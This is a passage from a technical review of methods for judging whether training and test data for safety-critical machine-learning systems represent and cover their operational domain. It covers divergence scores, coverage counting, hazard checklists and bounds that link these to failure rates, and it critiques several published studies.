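When a dataset differs slightly from its target, KL divergence is approximately χ²/(2n), so V should be about √(2 · KL). For range to intruder, that gives √(2 × 0.0236), or 0.22. The reported value is 0.0212, about a tenth of that.

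Larger mismatches allow another check, because V is always at least twice the total variation distance. A V of 0.1682 for relative altitude would mean that moving at most 8.4% of the rows could make the data match the target perfectly. That is hard to reconcile with data concentrated within 500 feet of zero and a target spread across the whole range.

The reported V for VerticalCAS's time to closest approach even contradicts the chi-squared result. With V = 0.0013 and 1.97 million rows, chi-squared would be at most 3.3. A test with 100 bins rejects only above about 123, so this parameter would have passed easily.

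A likely explanation is that the team also divided V by √(k − 1), or 9.95 for 100 bins. The paper's discussion mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom, but its formula omits this step. With the extra division, the expected V becomes 0.022 for range to intruder, close to the reported 0.0212, and 0.0062 for HorizontalCAS's time to closest approach, close to the reported 0.0060. Undoing the division also raises chi-squared for VerticalCAS's time to as much as 330, high enough for the test to reject, as the team reported.

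For intruder speed, the KL value implies a V of about 0.30. Dividing that by √19 for its 20 bins gives 0.068, more than three times the reported 0.0202. The shares of filled bins are also puzzling, since a range split into exactly 100 bins can't be 89.65% full.

Undoing the division changes four of the eight ratings for V. V rises to 1.67 for relative altitude, 2.35 for own vertical speed and 2.77 for bearing, so all three parameters fail on V as well as on KL. For range to intruder, V rises to 0.21 and the rating drops from excellent to moderate. The other four ratings stay the same, though the one for intruder speed is based on a V that is inconsistent with its KL value. If the tolerance is "good or better", only the two countdowns clearly pass the two-stage test.

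The correction also removes a disagreement between the KL and V ratings for altitude, vertical speed and bearing. The team attributed this disagreement to empty bins, which inflate KL. But bearing has almost no empty bins, and one empty bin in 100 adds only about 0.09 to its KL value of 1.12.

Even with the stated formula, the two sets of bands do not match. A KL value just under 0.05 is rated excellent, but for small differences it corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which is rated poor. With the extra division, V is far too low when the match is poor. If the target is uniform over 100 bins and the dataset has only one row in each of half of them, V is about 0.10, on the border between excellent and good. KL would be about 4.6, so the dataset would still fail if it had to pass both measures. Engineers who adopt the method should therefore keep KL, state exactly how they calculate V and set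 new tolerances.

### When the target is uncertain

In the DLR test, the target is taken as known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues at the University of Warwick instead assume that engineers must infer the target operational domain (TOD) from limited records, and report the distance as an interval.

They start from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible sets of proportions. It works like a batch of imaginary observations. Its mean y(c) is the share the analyst expects for condition c, and its strength n₀ is the number of imaginary observations. After n real observations, of which k(c) fall in condition c, the expected share is

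(n₀ · y(c) + k(c)) / (n₀ + n).

Suppose experts expect 5% of pedestrian encounters to happen on unlit roads at night, but 12 of 100 recorded encounters did. With a prior strength of n₀ = 5, the updated estimate is 11.7%, and with n₀ = 20 it is 10.8%. Analysts who can't justify a single strength keep the whole range from 5 to 20. Each prior in the range produces its own updated distribution, or posterior. The Warwick team measures the distance between the test suite and the posterior mean at each end of the range, and reports the two distances as an interval.

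The upper end of this interval is correct if the prior mean is fixed, but the lower end can be too high. For example, a suite with 11.2% unlit encounters would match the estimate exactly at a prior strength of about 13. The smallest distance in this two-way split is therefore zero, even though the distance is positive at both ends of the strength range. This error is on the cautious side because a safety argument depends on the upper end of the interval.

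The team's example has five factors with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which makes 32 categories. The suite of 1,600 generated scenarios deliberately over-samples difficult conditions, for instance with a weight of 1.4 on adverse weather and 1.25 on night. The total variation distance is 0.0011 for n₀ = 5, 0.0023 for n₀ = 10 and 0.0045 for n₀ = 20. The team concludes that the suite is highly representative, with a mismatch below 0.5%.

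Each of these distances is about 0.366 times n₀ / (n₀ + 1,600), which is what the formula gives if the operational counts have the same proportions as the suite and only the small effect of the prior separates them. The suite may therefore have stood in for the operational data, since the paper describes no separate set of operational records and uses the same symbol for both sets of counts. If so, the distance could never exceed 20/1,620, or 1.2%, however unrealistic the suite was.

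The example can therefore show how the strength of the prior affects the answer, but not whether the suite resembles real traffic. According to the probabilities printed in the paper, the suite and the prior mean are about 0.106 apart, which doesn't match the factor of 0.366 either. If independent records had confirmed the prior, the method would have returned about that distance, more than 20 times the reported upper end.

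The interval is also too narrow, because it reflects only the choice of prior strength. By chance alone, the proportions in 1,600 independent observations across categories like these would typically lie about 0.05 from the true proportions. Engineers could include this uncertainty by drawing many sets of proportions from each posterior and calculating the distance each time. The Warwick team lists two related problems for future work: real scenarios are often correlated, and the suite and the operational estimate often come from the same data.

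With these changes and separate operational records, the method would suit a safety case better than measuring a single distance from an assumed target. It would stop engineers from treating a few hundred recorded drives as the true profile.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A Dirichlet prior gives some probability to a listed condition that has never occurred, but that probability comes entirely from the prior. Good–Turing estimation uses the data instead. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of conditions that appear exactly once among n independent observations, the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen condition is about

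f₁ / n.

We can see why by removing one observation at random. Its condition is missing from the remaining data only if that observation was its sole example, which happens with probability f₁ / n.

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 independent pedestrian encounters, and 40 combinations of conditions, or cells, appear exactly once. About 0.4% of future encounters will then fall in cells the fleet has never recorded. If another 25 cells appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 0.6% for this share.

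This estimate needs no target distribution, so it complements the distances above. It can show engineers that their list of observed conditions is still growing, but it can't identify the missing conditions or show whether they are dangerous.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the conditions. If they record only four levels of light, it is likely that no cell will appear exactly once, which makes the estimate zero. If they record the exact position of every pedestrian, nearly every observation is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. They should therefore decide on the cells before they count the observations.

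Correlated frames can make the estimate far too low. If a fleet meets a wheelchair user once and the camera saves 300 frames, that condition appears 300 times instead of once, so f₁ excludes it. Engineers should count encounters or whole drives, not individual frames, as they should when estimating failure rates.

### Deriving the ODD from the data

All these methods assume that someone has already drawn the boundaries of the ODD. For complex systems this is hard to do by hand, because the limits of one parameter may depend on several others. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a way to derive the boundaries from recorded operation. It works as follows:

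1. Engineers remove duplicate records and place a smooth bump with a height of 1 on every remaining point. The bumps are wide where points are close together and narrow around isolated ones.
2. They combine the bumps into an affinity between 0 and 1. If aᵢ(x) is the height of bump i at condition x, the affinity is 1 − Π(1 − aᵢ(x)).
3. If they have examples of conditions that lie outside the ODD, they shrink the nearest bumps until the affinity at each example is below a set limit.
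4. They choose a threshold using valid records that they had set aside, so that at most a chosen share of future valid conditions falls below it. Anything above the threshold counts as inside the ODD.

The DLR team tested this on the two collision-avoidance advisors, whose true ranges are known. They built the VerticalCAS domain from 622,110 points and the HorizontalCAS domain from 385,925, then checked each against a million new samples. They allowed 10% of valid records to fall outside the domain.

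| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| All samples that lie inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted samples that lie inside it | over 99% | over 99% |
| Samples inside it that the method accepts | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The derived ODD rarely includes conditions outside the known ODD, but it omits a large part of the known ODD because the recorded flights didn't cover it. Omitting valid conditions is usually safer than including invalid ones, but a monitor based on the derived ODD would raise many needless alarms if aircraft began to fly in the omitted conditions.

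The method handles gaps much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. When the team excluded one region from the VerticalCAS domain, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points there. The new method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% once it had examples from the region.

It is less dependable when data are sparse. In an artificial test with five dimensions and a fixed threshold, the derived and true regions overlapped by at most 2.9% with the default bump width, but by up to 59.1% with a narrower one. Overlap is the volume common to both regions divided by the total volume they cover together.

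Christensen and colleagues stress that the derived region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records without a label and excludes safe conditions that nobody recorded. They have not tested the method when conditions change after development or when some labels are wrong, and they recommend using it alongside expert knowledge.

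An ODD derived from a dataset is also a poor standard for judging that dataset, because the dataset will fill it almost automatically. A team without images of rain can similarly improve its match by excluding rain from the ODD. The derived ODD doesn't provide an operational profile either, because the method discards duplicates and so loses how often each condition occurs. To measure representativeness, engineers still need separate records from the TOD that preserve those frequencies.

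## Which conditions must the data cover, and how is coverage counted?

Experts supply the list of conditions, and nobody can prove that it is complete. Engineers can count how many of the listed conditions and combinations appear in a dataset, but the result depends heavily on how they count. They rarely try to cover every combination, because ten conditions with five levels each give about 9.8 million combinations.

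### How experts draw up the list

Researchers on automated driving often describe a road scene in layers. The German PEGASUS project's scheme starts with the shape of the road, then adds signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, other road users, weather and light, and digital information such as map data. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines these layers with 21 driving behaviours. Each behaviour, together with settings for the layers, gives a family of test scenarios with its own pass and fail criteria.

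Layers give the possible conditions but not which of them can occur together. Christensen and colleagues therefore divide an operational design domain (ODD) into a taxonomy and an ontology. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as a car's speed, and their ranges. The ontology describes how parameters limit each other. For example, the faster a car goes, the wider it has to turn. Experts can often state the ranges easily but find the connections between parameters much harder to describe, especially when they depend on complex factors such as weather.

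*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and Adibhatla, 2023) starts from data instead of scenarios. It sorts the data that a model can encounter in operation into categories, then examines how each category could affect the model and the system around it.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for insufficiencies in a system's specification or implementation, then identify triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). For example, if a pedestrian detector performs poorly at low contrast, a dark coat at dusk could be a triggering condition. A triggering condition combined with an operational situation, such as a car approaching a crossing, makes a test scenario (*A Systematic Literature Review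 on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, 2025).

Good performance under one triggering condition may not carry over to another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection with laser scanners, reviews earlier work on performance targets and finds none that examined whether performance carries over. Without evidence that it does, engineers have to test each triggering condition separately.

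In criticality analysis, analysts study traffic to find circumstances that make accidents or near misses more likely, such as a parked van that hides a crossing, and try to work out why. The results help engineers decide which conditions need the most tests, but the analysis can only include dangers that someone has recorded or imagined.

### A checklist for computer vision

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) uses a method borrowed from the chemical industry to search for difficult images more systematically. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), experts combine each parameter of a system with guide words such as "no", "more" or "part of", then ask what each combination could mean and what harm it could do.

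The team modelled how information travels from a light source, through the air and off objects, to a camera and an algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters and used 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. These are three of the results:

| Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of a light source | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
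| Texture of an object | No | The surface looks uniform | The algorithm can't match points between two images |
| Positions of objects | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one object with another |

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts spent a year on the analysis. The experts produced 947 entries, which is more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

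Six experts tried out the checklist on stereo vision, which calculates distances from two camera images. They judged 552 entries irrelevant and 106 impossible to check from the images alone, then looked for the remaining 289 in three public datasets.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
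| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The newer Middlebury dataset has fewer images than the older one but far more of the hazards. All three datasets lacked many effects caused by multiple light sources, the air or the sensor.

The team also checked whether the hazards made the task harder. They outlined each hazard in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, depending on the algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the outlined areas doesn't explain the difference. The results for KITTI are less reliable because more than half of its pixels have no reference distance. The experiment had no comparison group of experts working without the checklist, who might have found the difficult areas just as well.

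Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) reported in a follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, that analysts could read the same generic entry in very different ways. The team therefore wrote a specific list of 117 hazards for stereo vision. They found 48 of these in at least one dataset they examined and 50 in none. The missing hazards included a cracked lens, a cloud of pollen and dried mud on one of the two cameras.

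The KITTI data contained 14 of the hazards on this shorter list, or 12%, compared with 26% in the earlier study, even though the team had added a second KITTI dataset. They had merged duplicates and also required each hazard to fill a reasonably large area with usable reference data. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its hazard list, and percentages from different lists aren't comparable.

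### How complete are such lists?

The CV-HAZOP team never considered its checklist final. A later thesis, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, reports that the list has more than 1,000 entries.

Engineers can roughly estimate how many conditions a list omits if experts work separately before comparing their lists. Suppose one expert lists 60 conditions, another lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's conditions. If the two worked independently, the second expert's 50 conditions are probably about half of all conditions, so the total is about 100. Together they listed 80, so about 20 are missing.

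Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals. With experts, it will usually underestimate the total, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. At least three authors covered each location in CV-HAZOP, so the team could have made this estimate, but the paper gives only the merged list.

Language models can suggest conditions with little effort, and several teams have tested them on hazard analysis. One common method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and the ways each control action could be unsafe. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, used language models for several STPA tasks and reported high accuracy on real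 analyses by engineers and researchers. But high accuracy against an existing analysis doesn't show that the analysis is complete.

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent omissions. A language model first lists the losses, the hazards and the controllers with their control actions. For each control action, ordinary software then creates four slots, one for each way an action can be unsafe under STPA. The model must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This guarantees that the analysis covers every listed action, but if the model omits a controller, the software creates no slots for it.

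The team also had the tool analyse itself and compared the results with 21 reference principles for safe analysis tools. A pair of strong models recovered 18 of them and a weaker pair recovered 12. A principle counted as recovered if the text matched certain word patterns, so the test doesn't measure the quality of the analysis. Still, the difference suggests that the number of omissions depends a lot on the model.

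In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, all of vehicles that drive off or accelerate unintentionally, and set aside 1,000 to test nine language models. Each model had to explain how a described scenario could become dangerous. They almost always identified correctly who was at risk, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of causes was only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models often left out road curvature, low friction, poor visibility or surrounding traffic.

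The prompt included the scenario, so this test doesn't measure how well a model can list conditions unaided. But if models omit conditions stated in the prompt, engineers shouldn't rely on them to confirm that a list is complete. Stronger models released since the test may omit fewer conditions.

Language models are easier to trust when a simulator can check their suggestions. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), models write unusual scenarios in a structured format that a simulator can run. If the navigation software crosses a safety limit, the tool flags the scenario as a previously unknown hazard. A useless suggestion wastes only one simulation run, but the simulator can't identify scenarios the models missed.

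### Pairwise and t-way coverage

Even with a complete list of conditions, engineers have to decide which combinations the data must cover. Ten conditions with five levels each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and an eleventh would raise that to 48.8 million.

A common compromise is pairwise coverage, the share of all possible pairs of values that appear in at least one data point. For example, one image of a child on a wet road at night covers "child and wet road", "child and night" and "wet road and night". In general, t-way coverage is the share of all combinations of t values that appear. If n conditions have v levels each, the number of these combinations is

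C(n, t) · vᵗ,

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions out of n. For ten conditions with five levels:

| Combinations of | Number | Covered by one image | Minimum number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 value | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 values | 1,125 | 45 | 25 |
| 3 values | 15,000 | 120 | 125 |
| 10 values | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

The minimum isn't always achievable, but a few dozen well-chosen images are enough for all the pairs.

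The method comes from conventional software testing, where many failures depend on only one or two inputs. Interaction faults cause failures only when several inputs take particular values at once. According to Kuhn (2023), the US standards agency NIST studied these faults in 15 years of medical-device recalls. If few failures depend on more than three inputs, three-way coverage will expose most of them.

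This argument is weaker for a neural network, because its output depends on every pixel. A detector might recognise people in dark coats, people at night, people in the rain and people behind parked cars, and handle every pair of these conditions, but miss someone when all four occur together. A dataset with full pairwise coverage may contain no image of all four together.

Coverage can still guide the choice of data. Kuhn (2024) recommends looking for problems in combinations missing from the training and test data. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used coverage to select images of handwritten digits that were hard for a model. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies the method to driving images, both to design test sets and to find gaps in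 a growing dataset.

### Projection coverage

Pairwise coverage requires only one example of each pair, however important the pair is. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) lets experts require more examples of important conditions by giving each value a weight. The number of images required for a combination is normally the product of its weights. If rain has a weight of 3 and curves a weight of 2, the dataset needs six images of rainy curves.

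Let N(c) be the number of images that contain combination c, and w(c) the number required. The k-projection coverage is

Σ min(N(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c),

where both sums run over every possible combination of k values. Because of the minimum, a hundred images of rainy curves count as only six, so they can't make up for a lack of sunny ones.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this with six driving conditions and set every weight to 1. The weather can be sunny, cloudy or rainy. The other five conditions have two values each: a straight or curved road, one or two lanes, the car's own lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is oncoming traffic. The count of pairs goes as follows:

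1. Weather forms a pair with each of the other five conditions. Each of these has 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, which makes 30.
2. The other five conditions form ten pairs among themselves. Each has 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, which makes 40.
3. A car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, so one combination is impossible. That leaves 69.

The team started with five images. A program then repeatedly chose the combination of conditions that would cover the most missing pairs, and a driving simulator produced the image. After six more images, the dataset covered all 69 pairs with 11 images, fewer than the 72 possible combinations of all six conditions.

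The 11 images can't cover all three-way combinations, because there are 12 for weather, road shape and oncoming traffic alone. They also provide little evidence of reliability. Even if they were independent draws from the operational profile, 11 correct results would show with 95% confidence only that the detector fails on less than about 24% of inputs.

The reduction grows with the number of conditions. For 20 conditions with three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, but 1,140 groups of three conditions with 27 combinations each make 30,780.) Finding the best images, however, becomes harder. Cheng and colleagues prove that for triples, even deciding whether one new image could raise the coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

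### Measuring the covered volume

For continuous conditions, such as speed or altitude, engineers can also measure how much of the space of possible values the data points fill. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues (2024) examined several ways of doing this.

A convex hull counts any gap between the data points as covered. Four points at the corners of a square give 100% coverage even if the middle is empty, and new points inside the hull never raise the score. The hull also becomes very slow to compute in many dimensions. Enclosing a ten-dimensional cube takes 1,024 points, one for each corner.

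Another option is to draw a sphere around each point and add up the volumes. Engineers then have to choose a radius, which largely determines the result. On the same square, 40 circles have a total area of 0.31 with a radius of 0.05 and 1.26 with a radius of 0.1, so coverage would be 126% with the larger radius. The total can exceed 100% because the circles overlap or extend past the edge. In ten dimensions, by contrast, a sphere with a radius of 0.1 fills only about one four-billionth of the cube.

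A kernel density estimate is a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each data point. Engineers can set a minimum density and list the regions that fall below it. Unlike a hull, the estimate shows gaps in the middle of the data. Hirschle and colleagues found a measure of this kind promising for higher-dimensional data. The result depends on the width of the bumps, which also made a large difference when Christensen's team derived an ODD from data.

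All three measures require a meaningful distance between conditions. This works for altitude, but there is no clear way to measure the distance between categories such as "wheelchair user" and "cyclist". Counting combinations avoids this problem but requires engineers to divide continuous conditions into bins.

### The DLR completeness study

The DLR team behind the representativeness study also tried to meet EASA's demand for complete coverage. The ForMuLA project had checked completeness by looking at a plot of mission patterns against operating environments. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, wanted a number and a list of gaps. They tested their method on VerticalCAS, the advisor that tells pilots to climb or descend, with 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data. It has five steps:

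1. **Grouping.** Engineers merge similar parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this doesn't hide a dangerous difference. VerticalCAS has only five variables, so the team skipped this step.
2. **Dependencies.** Engineers separate relationships that follow exactly from physics from those they must estimate from data. Estimated relationships show which combinations are unlikely, but they don't reduce the count if every combination has to be covered.
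3. **Constraints.** Engineers use the exact relationships to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless.
4. **Binning.** They divide each remaining parameter into bins, with smaller bins where a small change matters more for safety. The team used equal bins for simplicity.
5. **Counting.** They count the share of remaining cells that contain at least one data point and list the empty ones, so that they can simulate the missing scenarios.

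The team used 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time to closest approach and 9 for the previous advisory, which gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 states. They then reduced the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical speed to a single bin each, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 states.

One constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. The team assumes that the intruder flies level and that its own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A vertical separation of less than 100 feet counts as a conflict, and the ODD extends to 1,500 feet. With τ seconds left, the largest separation that still matters is

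h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 · τ) feet.

This is 260 feet with three seconds left and 633 feet with ten seconds left. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range remains relevant.

The other constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the team's aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. Together, the two constraints remove 60.2% of the 192,000 states.

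| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Cells with data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |

Coverage fell because the constraints removed 69% of the cells with data but only 60% of all cells. This is probably because aircraft that follow good advice move apart for the rest of the encounter, so many of the recorded states are diverging ones.

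The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody designed these flights to cover the ODD. The 1.97 million rows average about 305 per cell with data, so more flights of the same kind would add little coverage. Flights aimed at the gaps could be far more efficient. If each lasted 60 seconds and entered one new cell every second, about 1,240 would fill the remaining 74,415 cells.

### Does the smaller space keep every dangerous state?

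The DLR team says its method preserves every safety-relevant combination because it removes only those that are provably infeasible or non-critical. This claim is reasonable for the altitude limit as long as the intruder flies level, but it isn't true of the other reductions.

Fixing two variables makes the space 288 times smaller, while the two constraints together make it only about 2.5 times smaller. One of the fixed variables, the previous advisory, affects the output, but the team drops it because its role is to keep the advice consistent and it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate VerticalCAS network for each of the nine previous advisories. With their networks, a cell would count as covered after a test of just one of the nine, and a dangerous error in any of the other eight could go unnoticed.

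The result applies only to intruders in level flight because the intruder's vertical speed is fixed, although the team's ODD includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. If both aircraft can manoeuvre, they can close the gap twice as fast, so the altitude limit reaches 1,500 feet at 13 seconds instead of 26. The team mentions the faster closing speed but doesn't repeat the count with it.

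Removing diverging encounters is harder to defend because it assumes that the aircraft will keep moving away, whereas the altitude limit allows it to switch to its maximum closing speed at any moment. Suppose the intruder is 200 feet above, the aircraft is descending at 500 feet per minute, and 20 seconds remain. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft could reach the intruder's altitude well before the 20 seconds are up. Tests of a collision-avoidance system should look for this kind of error, but the method removes this state from the count.

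Some of the removed states lead to a conflict even if nobody changes course. If the aircraft are 50 feet apart and diverging at 600 feet per minute with three seconds left, they will be only 80 feet apart at the closest point, below the team's limit of 100 feet. A rough calculation suggests that about 500 of the 96,000 diverging cells are like this. They include some of the most urgent encounters.

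The team could have kept all five variables by requiring less than full coverage. According to the DLR representativeness study, EASA anticipates only pairwise coverage in its objective LM-16. The five variables have 19,280 pairs of values, and covering them would take at least 6,000 states. Pairwise coverage is probably too weak here, because whether two aircraft collide depends on altitude, vertical speed and time together.

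Three-way coverage would be a better compromise. Altitude, time and the aircraft's own vertical speed have 192,000 combinations, and each also needs a value for the intruder's speed and the previous advisory. If engineers vary those two values systematically, the same 192,000 states can include every three-way combination of all five variables. That is no more states than the DLR team had before applying its constraints. Three-way coverage would still miss some errors that require particular values of four or five variables, but it would test all nine previous advisories and all 32 intruder speeds.

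### What a covered cell shows

In the DLR study, one data point is enough to cover a cell. The team stresses that coverage shows only that the region was tested, not that the network behaves correctly there. They compare this to software testing, where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if it corrupts the program's state and the corruption reaches the output.

A single point may also miss an error elsewhere in its cell. Each cell spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, and the best advice can change within it. The count gives every cell the same weight, so engineers may spend much of their effort on encounters that almost never happen. The team would let engineers leave out very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees.

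The method measures coverage of the network's inputs, not of its internal representations. Inputs from different cells can produce almost the same activations, and inputs from the same cell can produce very different ones, so full coverage of the ODD doesn't mean that the tests have exercised the network's internal behaviour evenly. Neuron coverage was meant to measure that, but higher neuron coverage didn't lead to better tests. The DLR team considers input coverage and coverage of internal representations complementary and leaves the latter to future work.

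Engineers could require more than one point per cell. Supporting a failure rate of at most 1% in each cell would take about 300 tests per cell, or about 23 million tests across the 76,416 cells. This is feasible for VerticalCAS because its networks are tiny and the original table supplies the correct advice for comparison. The same number of tests for a pedestrian detector would require 23 million labelled images, many of them showing conditions that cameras rarely record.

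## What does a representativeness score say about the failure rate?

A representativeness score alone provides very little information about the failure rate, because it compares two sets of proportions and does not depend on where the model fails. A test set with too few of the conditions in which the model often fails can score well and still give a failure rate several times too low. Engineers can correct for the mismatch if they know the proportions that occur in use and have enough test images in every cell.

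### Two bounds on the error

As before, the failure rate in use is R_use = Σ π(c) · p(c), where π(c) is the share of cell c in use and p(c) is the failure rate in that cell. If q(c) is the cell's share in the test set, the expected rate on the test set is R_test = Σ q(c) · p(c). The two rates differ by

R_use − R_test = Σ (π(c) − q(c)) · p(c).

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so any share that some cells gain, other cells lose. The total gain is the total variation distance, TV. The difference is largest if the model always fails in the cells that gain and never fails in the cells that lose, so

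|R_use − R_test| ≤ TV.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) calls such bounds loose because they limit how far accuracy can move but don't predict its new value. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) gives a limit of twice the distance, but the factor of two is unnecessary because the gains and losses balance.

This bound is useless for rare failures because it adds the full distance to the failure rate measured in testing, however low that rate is. If a detector fails on 1 in 10,000 test images and the distance is 0.04, the failure rate in use could be as high as about 4% under the bound. For the bound to be useful, the distance would have to be about as small as the failure rate. Even a random sample of a million images, spread over 1,000 equally common cells, typically lies about 0.013 from the distribution it came from. Reducing that to 0.0001 would take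 about 16 billion images.

For a better bound, multiply and divide each term of R_use by q(c), which gives Σ (π(c)/q(c)) · q(c) · p(c). Replacing every ratio with the largest one, M, can only increase the sum, so

R_use ≤ M · R_test, where M = max π(c)/q(c).

This bound is a multiple of the test failure rate, so it stays small when that rate is small. Engineers can also use it to plan tests. If no condition is more than five times as common in use as in the test set, they can support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in use by showing a rate of 1 in 50,000 on the test set. That takes about 150,000 independent images without a failure instead of 30,000. If a condition that occurs in use is missing from the test set, M is infinite, which is reasonable because the tests provide no evidence about that condition.

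### An "excellent" match with four times the failures

Suppose a pedestrian detector operates in three conditions. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Share in use | Share in test set | Ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 94% | 0.96 | 0.01% |
| Rain | 9% | 5.8% | 1.55 | 0.1% |
| Night fog | 1% | 0.2% | 5 | 20% |

The KL divergence is 0.017 ("excellent" on the DLR scale) and Cramér's V is 0.14 ("good"). But the detector fails on 0.055% of test images and 0.218% of inputs in use, about four times the rate. Night fog causes 92% of the failures in use, yet only one test image in 500 shows it.

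The total variation distance is 0.04, so the first bound allows a failure rate of up to 4.06% in use. The second allows up to 0.276%, only about a quarter above the true rate.

The scores would be the same for a detector that failed on only 0.1% of foggy images. Its failure rate would be 0.019% in use and 0.015% on the test set, a much smaller gap. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in general, the change in accuracy depends only on the change in how often the model receives inputs it gets wrong. They illustrate this with two shifts that have the same total variation distance, one that lowers accuracy and one that preserves or improves it.

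The DLR bands allow much worse mismatches than this one. Suppose fog makes up 1% of use, but only one of two million test images shows it. With two categories, fog and no fog, KL is 0.089 and V is just over 0.10, so both are "good". The single foggy image also means the fog bin isn't empty, so the dataset passes the two-stage test if the tolerance is "good or better". But M, the largest ratio, is 20,000. A safety case should therefore report M alongside any overall score.

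The largest ratio, M, can be unreliable because it often comes from a rare condition whose share in use is poorly known. If fog actually made up 2% of use in the three-condition example, M would be 10 instead of 5. Engineers should calculate M with the highest plausible share for each condition.

### Reweighting the test results

Importance weighting corrects the estimate instead of bounding its error. Each test image from cell c has weight π(c)/q(c), as in the earlier correction for the test set with extra child pedestrians.

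With 10,000 test images, the example has 9,400 clear-day images, 580 rainy ones and 20 foggy ones. The expected numbers of failures are 0.94, 0.58 and 4. After weighting, they become 0.9, 0.9 and 20, which add up to 21.8 per 10,000, the correct rate in use.

The cost is a less precise estimate. If n(c) is the number of independent test images in cell c, the variance of the weighted estimate is

Σ π(c)² · p(c) · (1 − p(c)) / n(c).

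The 20 foggy images account for 97% of this variance. The standard error is 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for 10,000 images drawn at random from the operational profile. The weighted test set therefore gives an estimate only as precise as one from about 2,600 random images.

With 1,000 images in the same proportions, only two would show fog. The detector has a 64% chance of handling both correctly, in which case the weighted estimate would be about 0.02%, less than a tenth of the true rate. An engineer who put fog's measured failure rate of zero into the variance formula would also conclude that fog adds no uncertainty.

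An upper confidence limit for each cell avoids this mistake. Two foggy images without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in fog is below 78%, so fog could still add 0.78 percentage points to the overall rate. (When engineers add up limits for several cells, each limit needs a higher confidence level for the total to hold at 95%.)

If a cell has no test images, the upper limit on its failure rate is 100%, so the cell adds its whole share of use to the limit on the overall failure rate. The same applies to conditions that nobody has recorded. If a Good–Turing estimate puts 0.4% of future encounters in unseen cells, testing alone can't support a claim that the overall failure rate is below 0.4%.

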